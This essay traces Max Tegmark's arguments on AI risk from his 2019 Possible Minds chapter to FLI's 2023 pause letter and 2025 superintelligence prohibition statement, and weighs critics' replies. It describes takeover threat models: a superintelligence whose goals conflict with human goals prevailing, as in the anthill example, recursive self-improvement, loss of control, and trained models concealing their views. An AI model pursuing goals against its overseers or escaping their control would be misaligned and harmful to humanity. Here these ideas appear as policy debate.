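# Max Tegmark's 2019 Possible Minds Chapter and His Later Calls to Pause or Ban Superintelligence

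## What Tegmark argued in 2019

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who worked mainly on cosmology before he turned to artificial intelligence. He is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that he and four others founded in 2014 to keep powerful technologies from harming humanity. In 2019 he published a short chapter, "Let's Aspire to More Than Making Ourselves Obsolete", on how people should prepare for machines that can outthink them. The chapter is hopeful and treats very capable AI as something to steer towards. Tegmark wanted research into safety and an attractive picture of the future to aim at. The chapter is a useful record of his views before he began campaigning in 2023 for a pause in training the largest AI systems, and later for a ban on superintelligence.

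It belongs to an anthology, John Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019). Brockman, who founded the online salon Edge, gathered essays by twenty-five scientists, philosophers and other thinkers, with one older book as their touchstone: *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener was a founder of cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines steer themselves by feedback, and he warned that a machine able to learn would be under no obligation to decide as people would wish. His readers in the anthology drew very different lessons from him. Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype and a co-founder of FLI, thought that continued progress in AI could set off a runaway process that would probably kill everyone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted intelligent tools and saw no need for artificial conscious agents. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought the fear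 of a machine takeover was a muddle. "Experts can't agree", ran the headline of a review that Edge excerpted, *How will AI change our lives?* (2019), which was fair. (Quotations from the essays come from the book's pre-publication manuscript, working title *Deep Thinking*, which a US House committee released. The printed text may differ.)

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, whether it is biological or artificial. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans. This is a demanding standard. In *Smarter than us*, a 2017 interview with Tegmark for *The Observer*, Andrew Anthony remarked that a chess program no human can beat would be useless against a child at noughts and crosses. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the human level. Goal alignment means getting an AI to understand, adopt and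 keep human goals.

### Why people build AGI and avoid discussing it

Tegmark opens the chapter by writing that, after 13.8 billion years, the universe has become aware of itself through conscious life on one small planet. That life might spread through the cosmos and flourish for billions of years, or it might soon destroy itself because its technology outgrew its wisdom. From this cosmic perspective, he sees humanity as "rushing to make itself obsolete" with hardly any thought about the consequences, which he calls "embarrassingly lame".

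Tegmark argues from physics that such a machine is possible. Intelligence is a kind of information processing carried out by moving elementary particles, and no law of physics forbids an arrangement of particles that does it better than a brain. Others accept this but think AGI is more than a century away. Tegmark cites a survey in which AI researchers expected it within decades, but he treats the date as unimportant because the difference between thirty years and three hundred is small on a scale of billions of years. This cosmic framing makes the stakes enormous, but it also lets him avoid saying when AGI will arrive, which causes trouble later in the argument.

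Tegmark sees three forces pushing towards AGI. The most obvious is money. When a machine does a job better and more cheaply than a person, its makers profit and its customers pay less, and this incentive remains even if the displaced workers never find new jobs. Affordable AGI would by definition do every job more cheaply, so he says that anyone who promises people will always find new well-paid work is predicting that AI researchers will fail. This argument depends on AGI being affordable, which his definition doesn't guarantee because it covers what a machine can do but not what it costs to run. A machine that matched an accountant at ten times the price would leave the accountant in work.

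Curiosity also drives people in this direction, even without profit, as it did when scientists discovered nuclear weapons and ways to engineer pandemics. The desire for longer and healthier lives is another motive, since AI helps medical research. Some enthusiasts hope to escape death altogether by uploading their minds.

Tegmark gives several reasons for the silence about such high stakes. He borrows Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and adds that spokesmen for companies and universities often deny risks that they privately admit. He also blames wishful thinking and bad extrapolation, as when Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. Finally,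 he argues that people avoid thinking about a threat when they believe they can do nothing about it.

Tegmark had once felt that last way himself. In *Life 3.0*, his earlier book on AI, Tegmark (2017) describes leaving London's Science Museum in tears in 2014 because it seemed to him that humanity was making itself obsolete and that nobody could prevent it. After three years of running FLI, he was no longer so gloomy. He had watched AI safety move from the fringe of the field to the mainstream, and he now called himself a "mindful optimist", someone who expects good things to happen if people plan carefully and work hard for them. He wrote the chapter with the same outlook.

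### Steering towards a good future

Tegmark thinks people are rushing to build the technology that will replace them, with little thought for what could go wrong. He proposes that they instead "envision an inspiring future and steer toward it". AGI might help cure disease, end poverty and deal with climate change, and he argues that the more detailed people's shared vision of such a world is, the harder they will work together to reach it. He compares the usual dystopian forecasts to a student who comes for career advice and can imagine herself in ten years only in a cancer ward or a cemetery.

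Tegmark had made much the same case to a larger audience in his 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*. The talk compares AI to a rocket, a comparison he credits to Tallinn. A rocket needs power, but its builders also have to work out how to steer it and where it should go. He said that AI was gaining power quickly, that a few people were working on the steering, and that almost nobody was discussing the destination. The talk also uses language that is much less prominent in the chapter. It says that technology should empower people and not overpower them, and that everything depends on winning a "wisdom race" between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. The nearest equivalent in the chapter is a closing hope that AGI will make people "the masters of our own destiny".

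The plan calls for a shared vision of the future, which Tegmark's own evidence suggests will be hard to reach. In the TED talk, he reports an FLI opinion poll in which most respondents wanted superintelligence built and many wanted life to spread into the cosmos, but he found "total disagreement" about the role humans should have. In *Life 3.0*, he lays out a dozen scenarios, including a libertarian utopia, a benevolent machine dictator, a superintelligence locked up as an "enslaved god" and human extinction, and reports that his friends and colleagues reached no consensus about which they liked. Tegmark concludes that people should talk more, but one could equally conclude that a shared vision, if it ever comes, may come too late to guide AI development.

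Tegmark turns to the Asilomar AI Principles for nearer-term guidance. These twenty-three principles came out of an FLI conference in California in January 2017. Tegmark describes how FLI's team condensed a pile of reports on AI into one list, sent it to the participants for comment, had small groups rewrite it at the conference and then surveyed everyone. The organisers kept only the principles that at least 90% of attendees supported, which excluded some of Tegmark's own favourites. More than a thousand AI researchers later signed, as did several industry leaders, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

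In the chapter, Tegmark says that the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) have "real teeth" because they openly mention superintelligence, existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to become more capable. The most alarming word in the institute's 2015 open letter had been "pitfalls". *Life 3.0* offers a test: negate a principle and see whether the result is something people actually say. Someone who calls superintelligence impossible, for instance, contradicts the principle against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. The principles therefore rule out some opinions, but they include no regulator, no penalty and no level of capability at which work should stop. The two that come closest to a restriction say that self-improving systems should be subject to "strict safety and control measures"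 and that superintelligence should "only be developed" for the benefit of all humanity, but neither was binding.

Tegmark picks out three short-term goals from the list:

- avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons;
- share the wealth that AI creates broadly enough to benefit everyone;
- accompany investment in AI with funding for research on keeping it beneficial, including how to make systems robust against malfunction and hacking.

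Tegmark had already named the same three in 2017, when Anthony asked him what he would say to an upcoming United Nations meeting.

He explains the first two as bad Nash equilibria, the term in game theory for situations where no party can do better by changing course alone, but all would do better if they changed together. Two countries that each build killer drones because the other does are stuck in one, and Tegmark fears that such a race would push the price of anonymous assassination towards zero. Companies or countries racing to build AGI could get stuck just as easily, and the Asilomar list includes a principle against cutting corners on safety in a race. Yet Tegmark does not apply the analysis to AGI, where it might have led him to ask for more than research funding.

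### The deadline and the anthill

Tegmark says safety research has a "strict deadline" because researchers must work out how to make AI understand, adopt and retain human goals before AGI arrives. These are three separate problems. When Andreas Lubitz crashed an airliner into a mountainside in 2015, the autopilot followed his command to descend because it had no understanding of what people want. A more intelligent machine might understand what people want but not adopt their goals, and pursue something else. A machine that did adopt them might lose them as it learned or rewrote itself.

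Tegmark's reason for the deadline is an argument about competence, and it is short enough to set out in steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals.
2. A superintelligent AI is therefore better at accomplishing its goals than humans are at accomplishing theirs.
3. So if the two sets of goals conflict, the AI will prevail.

In Tegmark's argument, a superintelligence need not be malicious to harm people, just as people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam have nothing against ants. His TED talk uses the example of the West African black rhino, which humans drove to extinction because they were smarter and had different goals, not because they hated rhinos. (The 2017 interview as printed names "incompetence" as the worry, but the anthill example follows directly, and Tegmark plainly meant competence.) If machines are weak, the worst case is some damage before people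 fix the problem, but on this argument people could not fix a problem caused by a superintelligence.

Tegmark moves too quickly from the second step to the third. To prevail, an AI needs some means of acting on the world as well as the intelligence to use it, and a definition of intelligence cannot show that it would have those means. Tegmark could fill this gap with his own account of the economics. If machines do every job more cheaply, people will give them the jobs, and the machines will gain control over factories, money and infrastructure as a result. He does not make this connection in the chapter.

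Even if researchers meet the deadline, Tegmark thinks they will have solved only half the problem. People often tell him to build machines smarter than humans and let the machines work out what is right. He replies that this confuses intelligence with morality. Intelligence can serve bad goals as well as good ones, he argues, and a more intelligent Hitler would not have made the world better. He doesn't think obedience is the answer either, because a superintelligence that did exactly what its owner wanted would be like Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised deportations to the death camps, "on steroids". It would carry out any order with ruthless efficiency and no conscience. Somebody therefore has to decide what the goals should be, and Tegmark thinks it irresponsible to put that off until the engineers have finished. He doesn't say who should decide, and he notes that when Wiener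 wrote of conduct "acceptable to us", he did not say who "us" was.

Tegmark says that what critics call scaremongering is known at MIT as safety engineering. He gives the example of NASA, whose engineers thought through everything that might go wrong before putting astronauts on top of a 110-metre rocket full of fuel, and he credits this work for the mission's success. He adds in the talk that people have usually learned from accidents, inventing the fire extinguisher after fires and the seat belt after car crashes, and that this is a poor way to handle a technology whose first serious accident may be the last. The NASA comparison also supports being able to pause, since a launch director who finds a fault can hold the countdown. Tegmark writes a lot in the chapter about making AI safe, but nothing about delaying its development.

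### Pinker's objection

Two chapters later in the same book, Pinker argues that the worry rests on a confusion. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and the ends come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He says humans want to dominate because natural selection, a competitive process, made them that way, and engineers have no reason to build the same drives into a machine. This is a good reply to films about robot uprisings, but it doesn't answer Tegmark, who agrees that intelligence doesn't favor any particular goal and whose anthill example doesn't depend on a wish to dominate anyone.

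Pinker also rejects the fear that an AI might do harm by pursuing a goal too literally, such as by flooding a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge untested. The machine must also be able to rewire human brains yet unable to tell what its makers meant. Pinker says that working out what a speaker intends is an essential part of intelligence.

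This is hard to reconcile with Pinker's first point, that goals come from outside intelligence. If they do, a very intelligent machine may understand exactly what people meant and still have no inclination to do it. Pinker has shown, at most, that a superintelligence would understand human goals. Getting it to adopt them is the second of Tegmark's three problems, and by Pinker's own account intelligence does not solve it.

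Pinker's other objections are stronger. He doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argues that knowledge of the world comes from testing explanations against reality, one domain at a time, and that faster chips do not speed up those tests. An AI bent on power would also need people to build its processors and robots, and without their help it would be "an impotent brain in a vat". Both points challenge the weak third step of Tegmark's argument. Pinker also held that AI was nowhere near general intelligence, but he was describing the systems of 2018, and later ones have made that remark outdated.

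Pinker and Tegmark disagree mainly about testing. Pinker points out that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95% over the twentieth century, because governments and engineers used accident statistics to improve rules and designs. He expects the same habits to make AI safe. Tegmark admires these habits but doubts that people will apply them in time without deliberate effort, or that anyone would survive an AGI disaster to learn from it. In 2019, neither man had evidence about how a machine smarter than its testers behaves when tested. Pinker is nonetheless blunter than Tegmark in his advice, saying "Don't build one" of a computer that is malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof.

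### What Tegmark did not ask for

Tegmark wanted people to reach AGI, but with the safety work done first. His chapter does not call for a pause, a moratorium or a licensing system for AI developers. The only thing he wanted to hold back was the arms race in autonomous weapons. He supported prohibiting these weapons and thought prohibition worked, saying in the talk that biologists and chemists had successfully pushed for bans on biological and chemical weapons.

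Tegmark was not sure that humans had to stay in charge. He told Anthony that machines might outsmart people and take control, but added, "That doesn't have to be a bad thing, necessarily." Children do not mind living with more intelligent parents, he said, because their parents' goals are in line with theirs, and many religious people are happy to believe that a greater intelligence watches over them. He thought that humans should stop basing their self-worth on being the most intelligent beings around. In the chapter he is more guarded and only asks whether people should aim to control superintelligent machines or to make sure that the machines share human values, though he seems to accept either as long as the values are right.

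This leaves a gap in the argument. Tegmark says that alignment research must finish before AGI arrives, but he has no plan for what to do if it won't, and he has already declined to discuss when AGI will arrive. The date may not matter on a cosmic scale, but it matters a great deal to a research programme whether there are thirty years left or three hundred. If the research is running late, people could speed it up or slow down AGI development, and Tegmark proposes only speeding up the research.

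Tegmark had considered the second and rejected it. *Life 3.0* includes a scenario he calls "1984", which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) summarises as a human-run surveillance state that permanently prevents superintelligence by banning certain kinds of AI research. Tegmark writes in the book that "the only viable path to broad relinquishment of technology" runs through a global totalitarian state. His reason is again economic. If some countries give up a transformative technology and others do not, those that keep it grow richer and stronger until they can take over. China invented gunpowder but developed firearms less aggressively than the Europeans did, and it lost the First Opium War to Britain. In another scenario, "Reversion", a drastically reduced humanity escapes the technology by returning to medieval farming, but Tegmark thought this unlikely to last.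 He also thought giving up on progress would be fatal in the long run, since an asteroid or supervolcano would eventually wipe out a species without the means to stop it. "Nobody here is talking about stopping technology," he told Anthony, and he compared being for or against AI to being for or against fire.

These are arguments against giving up a technology broadly and permanently. A narrower measure, such as halting the most dangerous work until safety research catches up, would not obviously require a world dictatorship, though it would face the same problem of countries refusing to join. Tegmark did not discuss such a measure in the chapter or in the "1984" section of his book.

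## The 2023 call for a pause

In May 2022, ten months before he asked AI companies to pause, Tegmark thought a slowdown was unachievable. "It's not feasible to slow down the progress in capability," he told Robert Wiblin in Wiblin and Harris's *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution...* (2022), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He considered it "very feasible" to speed up safety research, which was still the plan of his 2019 chapter.

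He was much more pessimistic, though, and said his optimism had peaked while he was writing the last chapter of *Life 3.0*, when AI researchers seemed to be accepting that the problem was real. He thought technology companies had since lobbied against regulation and nudged safety work towards topics that did not threaten their revenue. He had recently urged the European Parliament to close a loophole that would have exempted general-purpose systems from the EU's AI Act.

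Tegmark was also disappointed by how AI was advancing. He had hoped that general intelligence would be hard to build and would come from designs people could understand, but companies were getting striking results by making the same opaque networks bigger. He called this "the worst-case scenario". He took some comfort from the models' limitations, since one he had tried the day before could not multiply 11 by 13. When Wiblin asked whether humanity was sleepwalking into disaster, he said yes, unless it changed course. By mid-2022, Tegmark already held most of the beliefs that would justify a pause, but he didn't believe one could happen.

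OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a successor model, GPT-4, in March 2023. About a week later, FLI finished an open letter.

### What the letter asked for

The central demand of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not agree on one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

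The letter does not explain who would verify the pause or how anyone could tell, before a system was trained, that it would be more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after the letter, partly addresses this. It proposes using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it does not name the threshold.

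Labs and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would meanwhile help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, mark AI-generated material, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research. FLI conceded in its FAQs that this policy work would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months.

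Earlier in the letter, FLI makes a stricter demand, that nobody should build powerful AI until people have good reason to trust that it will do good and that they can manage its risks. This condition has no time limit and, taken literally, would have kept the labs waiting long after the six months ran out. It is similar in form to the conditional prohibition that FLI demanded in 2025.

Much of the letter repeats ideas from the 2019 chapter. FLI asks whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which is the fear in the chapter's title. It cites the Asilomar principle that advanced AI deserves planning and care in proportion to its importance, but adds that this planning is not happening. Like the chapter, the letter ends hopefully, saying that humanity can enjoy a long "AI summer", using the systems it already has while society adapts.

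The request to stop and the role for governments in enforcing it are both new. FLI also objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", whereas Tegmark's chapter did not specify who should decide. In *Life 3.0* he had argued that giving up a technology broadly would require a global totalitarian state. The letter cites technologies that societies have restrained without such a state, including human cloning and changes to the human germline. These restrictions are narrow, as the pause would have been, so the two positions are compatible.

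Tegmark and FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations. When it went public on 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. The list had some errors at first because people shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added names without permission.

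### Why Tegmark changed his advice

Tegmark gave his reasons in April 2023 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Max Tegmark: The Case for Halting AI Development*. He had long hoped to win the wisdom race by making wisdom grow faster, but he now thought he was losing that race. AI capabilities had advanced faster than he expected, while technical safety research and regulation had advanced more slowly.

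GPT-4 impressed Tegmark partly because its design was simple. For each word it produces, information passes through the network once, in one direction, without the loops that let a brain mull something over. He thought that if such a crude machine could reason so well, human-like intelligence was easier to build than people had supposed, and modest improvements might bring further large advances. In 2019 he had treated the arrival date of AGI as a detail. Now it was the main reason for his change of policy, because he expected AGI sooner, which left less time to finish the safety research that had to come first.

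His other reason was competition. Tegmark thought that the heads of the leading labs were mostly idealists who would have liked more time but could not take it. A company that stopped alone would lose ground to its rivals, and its shareholders could replace the executive responsible. He called this "Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander's name for situations in which competition drives everyone towards a result nobody wants. Tegmark hoped that the letter would put pressure on all the companies at once, which he saw as the only way they could stop together.

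In 2019 Tegmark applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons but not to AGI. Once he extended it to AGI, a coordinated halt was the obvious thing to ask for.

It was less obvious that anyone would agree to a pause. In 2022 Tegmark had cited the money to be made as a reason why people would not stop, and the sums had grown since. His best precedent, which FLI also used, was the biologists who halted experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules at another conference at Asilomar. But those biologists could settle much of the matter among themselves, whereas the AI labs had to answer to investors, so the precedent is weaker evidence that companies can pause.

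### The asteroid essay

The letter's language is cautious, and its main text contains neither "superintelligence" nor "extinction". Within a month, Tegmark was using both words freely. In his TIME essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) asks readers to imagine that astronomers have found an asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them think it has at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. People would surely try to deflect it. He says half of AI researchers think AI poses at least that much risk, yet the response has been "denial, mockery, and resignation", much as in the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians and celebrities ignore a comet.

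Most of the essay lists excuses and answers them. Tegmark replies to people who say that superintelligence is a distant problem that experts have cut their forecasts sharply. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had recently shortened his estimate for general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 or less. Others expect progress to level off once machines match humans. Tegmark answers them with an argument from the mathematician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpasses people at every such task can design a better machine, which can then design an even better one. Sceptics had pointed out that large language models seemed unlikely to improve themselves quickly in this way. Tegmark answers that the first AGI could look for a better design instead of improving the same kind of model. He argues that better designs must exist because Einstein's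 brain ran on 12 watts and learned physics from far less data than GPT-4 did.

He also lists four precautions that engineers might have taken with powerful AI: not teaching it to code, not connecting it to the internet, not giving outside programmers access to it, and not starting an arms race. Companies had already ignored all four. He repeats the black rhino example from his 2018 talk to explain why a superintelligence could be deadly without being hostile, then argues for a pause, writing, "We need more time."

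The asteroid comparison is vivid but loose. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, while the 10% figure for AI comes from personal opinions about something that has never happened. The comparison also undersells Tegmark's case in one way, because superintelligence, unlike an asteroid, will arrive only if somebody builds it.

The opinions come from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which contacted about 4,270 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 (17%) replied. For the question closest to Tegmark's claim, respondents estimated how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Only 162 people answered that question, and their median answer was 10%, which is where "half" and "at least 10%" come from.

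Tegmark dropped the words about disempowerment and presented half of 162 respondents as half of all AI researchers. The question's wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts asked another random group a broader question, without the phrase about control, and the median answer was only 5%. An AI catastrophe of any kind must be at least as likely as one that happens in a particular way, so if both groups thought alike, their answers were inconsistent and plainly not the result of careful calculation.

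Still, later evidence supports the claim better than its original source did. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Tegmark could have said that a large minority of researchers, perhaps half, saw a serious risk.

### Objections to the pause

Some of the sharpest critics were researchers who study the harms AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, and others argued that the letter was sensationalist, promoted a science-fiction scenario and neglected present problems. This was awkward for FLI, which had listed a paper Gebru co-wrote, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, first in its evidence on the risks of AI. FLI replied in its FAQs that people could be concerned about both present and future harms, and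 that it had supported laws and standards against discrimination and misinformation. It added that even if AGI was hype, malicious people could still misuse existing systems.

FLI was right that one can worry about both. But the pause itself would not have addressed biased or deceptive systems no stronger than GPT-4, because labs could have kept selling them. Any help for people already harmed by AI would have come from FLI's other proposals, such as liability and audits. The critics also had a point about the evidence for "human-competitive" machines. In March 2023, FLI relied on companies with a commercial interest in the claim, citing a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and a technical report by OpenAI. Later models have made the charge of hype hard to sustain.

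Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, had the opposite complaint. In TIME on the day of the launch, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that he had not signed the letter because it was "asking for too little". He wanted an indefinite halt because he thought that solving alignment might take decades and that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

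It is hard to see how Tegmark could disagree with the first part, since he had told Wiblin that alignment might take decades, far longer than six months. FLI answered that the pause could "help channel the political will" for the longer work. This is a reasonable political argument, but it makes the pause a means to something else, whereas the letter presents it as the thing to do now.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought a pause of any length would be unworkable and harmful. They discussed it together online that April. Ng argued that only governments could stop every team from building larger models, and that it would be terrible policy for them to halt a technology they did not understand. Both men preferred to regulate products and leave research alone. LeCun thought human-level AI was still far off and that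 nobody could make it safe before someone had a design for it.

Tegmark replied most directly that September, when Albergotti (2023) put similar doubts to him in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, published by the news site Semafor. Tegmark said that governments already regulate dangerous research as well as products, and that a scientist who wants to make a bird flu more lethal needs strict oversight before starting. On enforcement, he said that few companies make the chips for large training runs, and that the data centres use so much power that they are visible from space. He said governments could start by requiring chip makers to know who their big customers are.

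This answer was decent for 2023, but Tegmark weakened it later in the same interview. When Albergotti asked about smaller and more efficient models, Tegmark said they made everything "even more scary", since a brain runs on about 20 watts and engineers would eventually match it. If so, a limit on computation would restrict fewer of the capable models as methods improve.

Tegmark said the objection he heard most loudly was about China. FLI argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That may be true, but it is a reason to keep the pause short, and Yudkowsky had just given a good reason to make it long. Tegmark himself went further, writing in TIME that the race to superintelligence was "a suicide race" because whoever built an uncontrolled one would lose control along with everyone else. He told Albergotti that the Chinese Communist Party had its own reasons to stop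 a company from building something that could overthrow the party, and that it had cracked down on its technology firms harder than the United States had.

This partly answers his old worry about gunpowder, that a country which gives up a powerful technology will lose to one that doesn't. Whoever held gunpowder could control it, but the owner of a superintelligence might not be able to. However, the letter's threshold was just above GPT-4, far below superintelligence. A somewhat better model would give its owner an advantage without ending the world, so the gunpowder argument still applies to such models.

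### After the six months

By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, but no pause had come, and the leading companies were still working on larger models. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that their executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom", the same explanation he had given Fridman in advance.

Tegmark was surprisingly cheerful about the result. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he told Albergotti. He had mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, because people had hidden their fears to avoid looking like Luddites. He thought the letter had been an overwhelming success by that measure. The US Senate had held hearings, Britain was about to host the first international summit on AI safety, and a recent poll had found that two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

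FLI probably wanted both to secure the immediate pause it asked for and to build political will. In its FAQs, published two days after the launch, it called a pause by the competing companies its "central hope", but it also wrote of building political will. Tegmark was talking in September about this second aim, which had gone well. He doesn't seem to have been redefining success after failing, because FLI had stated the aim long before anyone could call the letter a failure.

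His demands had also changed a little. He now wanted an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which would require companies to show that a system was safe before releasing it. A company that could not yet show this would have to wait until it could, so the safety standard would determine how long the pause lasted, rather than a preset number of months. This answers Yudkowsky's complaint better than the letter did, though it depends on regulators knowing how to test for safety.

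Tegmark gave a gloomier account in *How to Keep AI Under Control*, a TED talk he delivered in October 2023 and TED released at the start of November. He admitted that events had gone even worse than he had warned in his talk five years earlier. He was surprised that AI had advanced so quickly, shortening forecasts of AGI from decades to a few years, and that governments had let companies get that far without meaningful regulation.

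Tegmark's first surprise is a fair admission that he was wrong. His second is odder, because he had not asked for such regulation in the 2019 chapter. Governments were also beginning to act, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023.

Tegmark still did not oppose superintelligence itself. MIT News quotes him telling Steve Rose of The Guardian that building a superintelligence people could control "could be the greatest empowerment moment in human history". MIT News gives no date for the interview, but Tegmark made the same point in his April 2023 TIME essay, where he wrote that an aligned superintelligence might end disease and poverty and help life flourish across the cosmos. In the TED talk he still thought that people could build safe AI if they took the time, by requiring mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. But he now stressed that most of what people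 want from AI does not require superintelligence, and he asked for a pause in the race to build it.

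## From a pause to a prohibition, 2024 to 2026

The objection Tegmark heard most in 2023 was that China would not slow down. He answered it at length in his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, which attacks what Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the "entente" strategy. Under it, a coalition of democracies scales up AI quickly, keeps advanced chips from its adversaries and turns its lead into military superiority. The coalition then offers a share of the benefits to countries that support it. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union fell.

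### A race nobody can win

Tegmark replies that a lead in AI is worthless to a country that cannot control what it builds. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a "suicide race", a phrase he had already used in TIME, both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. He calls the race to AGI a suicide race because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. As in 2019, he says the exact date of AGI does not matter, but he now has a better reason than the scale of cosmic time, which he cited then. He cares only about whether AGI or a way to control it comes first, so thirty years would be too short if the control problem took forty.

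His evidence is mostly about how little alignment research has achieved. Companies train language models not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Researchers cannot properly measure or even define a language model's goals. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and he thinks research on aligning these hybrids has barely begun.

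Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argues that a company claiming to have a secret plan must be lying, because if it lost the race to AGI, it would want the winner to have a working plan too. The argument is clever, but a company might keep quiet because its plan is unfinished or the same research would help a rival build AGI sooner.

Amodei agrees that machines could take over, so he and Tegmark differ mainly on how likely this is. In a debate in late 2025, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark said that Amodei had talked of a 15–25% chance of disaster. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI stayed as lightly regulated as it was. If the risk is 20%, the winner of the race has an 80% chance of keeping control, and a government that dreaded a Chinese victory might accept those odds. Racing would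 then be reckless but not a suicide race in Tegmark's sense, whereas at 90% neither government has a reason to race.

### Tool AI

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars, personalised teaching and the protein-folding software that had just won its makers a Nobel Prize. He also counts today's military AI, since generals do not want to lose control of their weapons. He wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with such tools, provided the tools meet legally binding safety standards. The standards would be light for low-risk products and strict for dangerous ones, much as governments regulate fentanyl more strictly than hammers.

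AGI would fail the standards for now, because nobody can show that it is controllable. Its developers would have to wait for approval, as under the 2023 proposal by Tegmark for a system modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He wants them to quantify the risks, as makers of nuclear reactors must when they estimate the annual risk of a meltdown. For the most dangerous systems, he wants the rules to cover development as well as sale. In 2019 he named profit as the most obvious force pushing people towards AGI. He now hopes the profit motive will encourage safety, since the first company to solve the control problem could make a fortune selling AGI.

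He also answers his old argument about China and gunpowder. He argues that a country loses nothing by giving up a machine it can't control, so each government can adopt standards out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty. The United States and China could later harmonise their rules and put pressure on other countries. This works only if governments share his view of the risk. A government that believed Amodei's odds would still see something to gain by racing.

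In the 2019 chapter, Tegmark hoped that AGI would help cure disease, end poverty and make people "the masters of our own destiny". By 2024 he expected most of those benefits to come from tools and said that AGI would add little for the time being. He used a similar metaphor in the 2025 debate, saying that humanity had worked for hundreds of thousands of years to become "the captains of our own ship" and that building superintelligence would throw this away. He now saw superintelligence as a threat to the control over their future that he had once hoped AGI would give people.

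Tegmark defines a tool partly by whether people can control it, so an AGI that they learned to control could qualify as Tool AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI and became its executive director, uses a different distinction in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that systems with only one or two of these are much easier to keep as tools. He also proposes limits on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI, which would give regulators a measurable quantity that Tegmark's definition lacks.

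### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI turned the argument into a public demand on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence with a short preamble. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement calls for a prohibition on developing it until two conditions hold:

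1. there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
2. there is "strong public buy-in".

The supporters were much more varied than in 2023. The press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; FLI's website now gives it a later date), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

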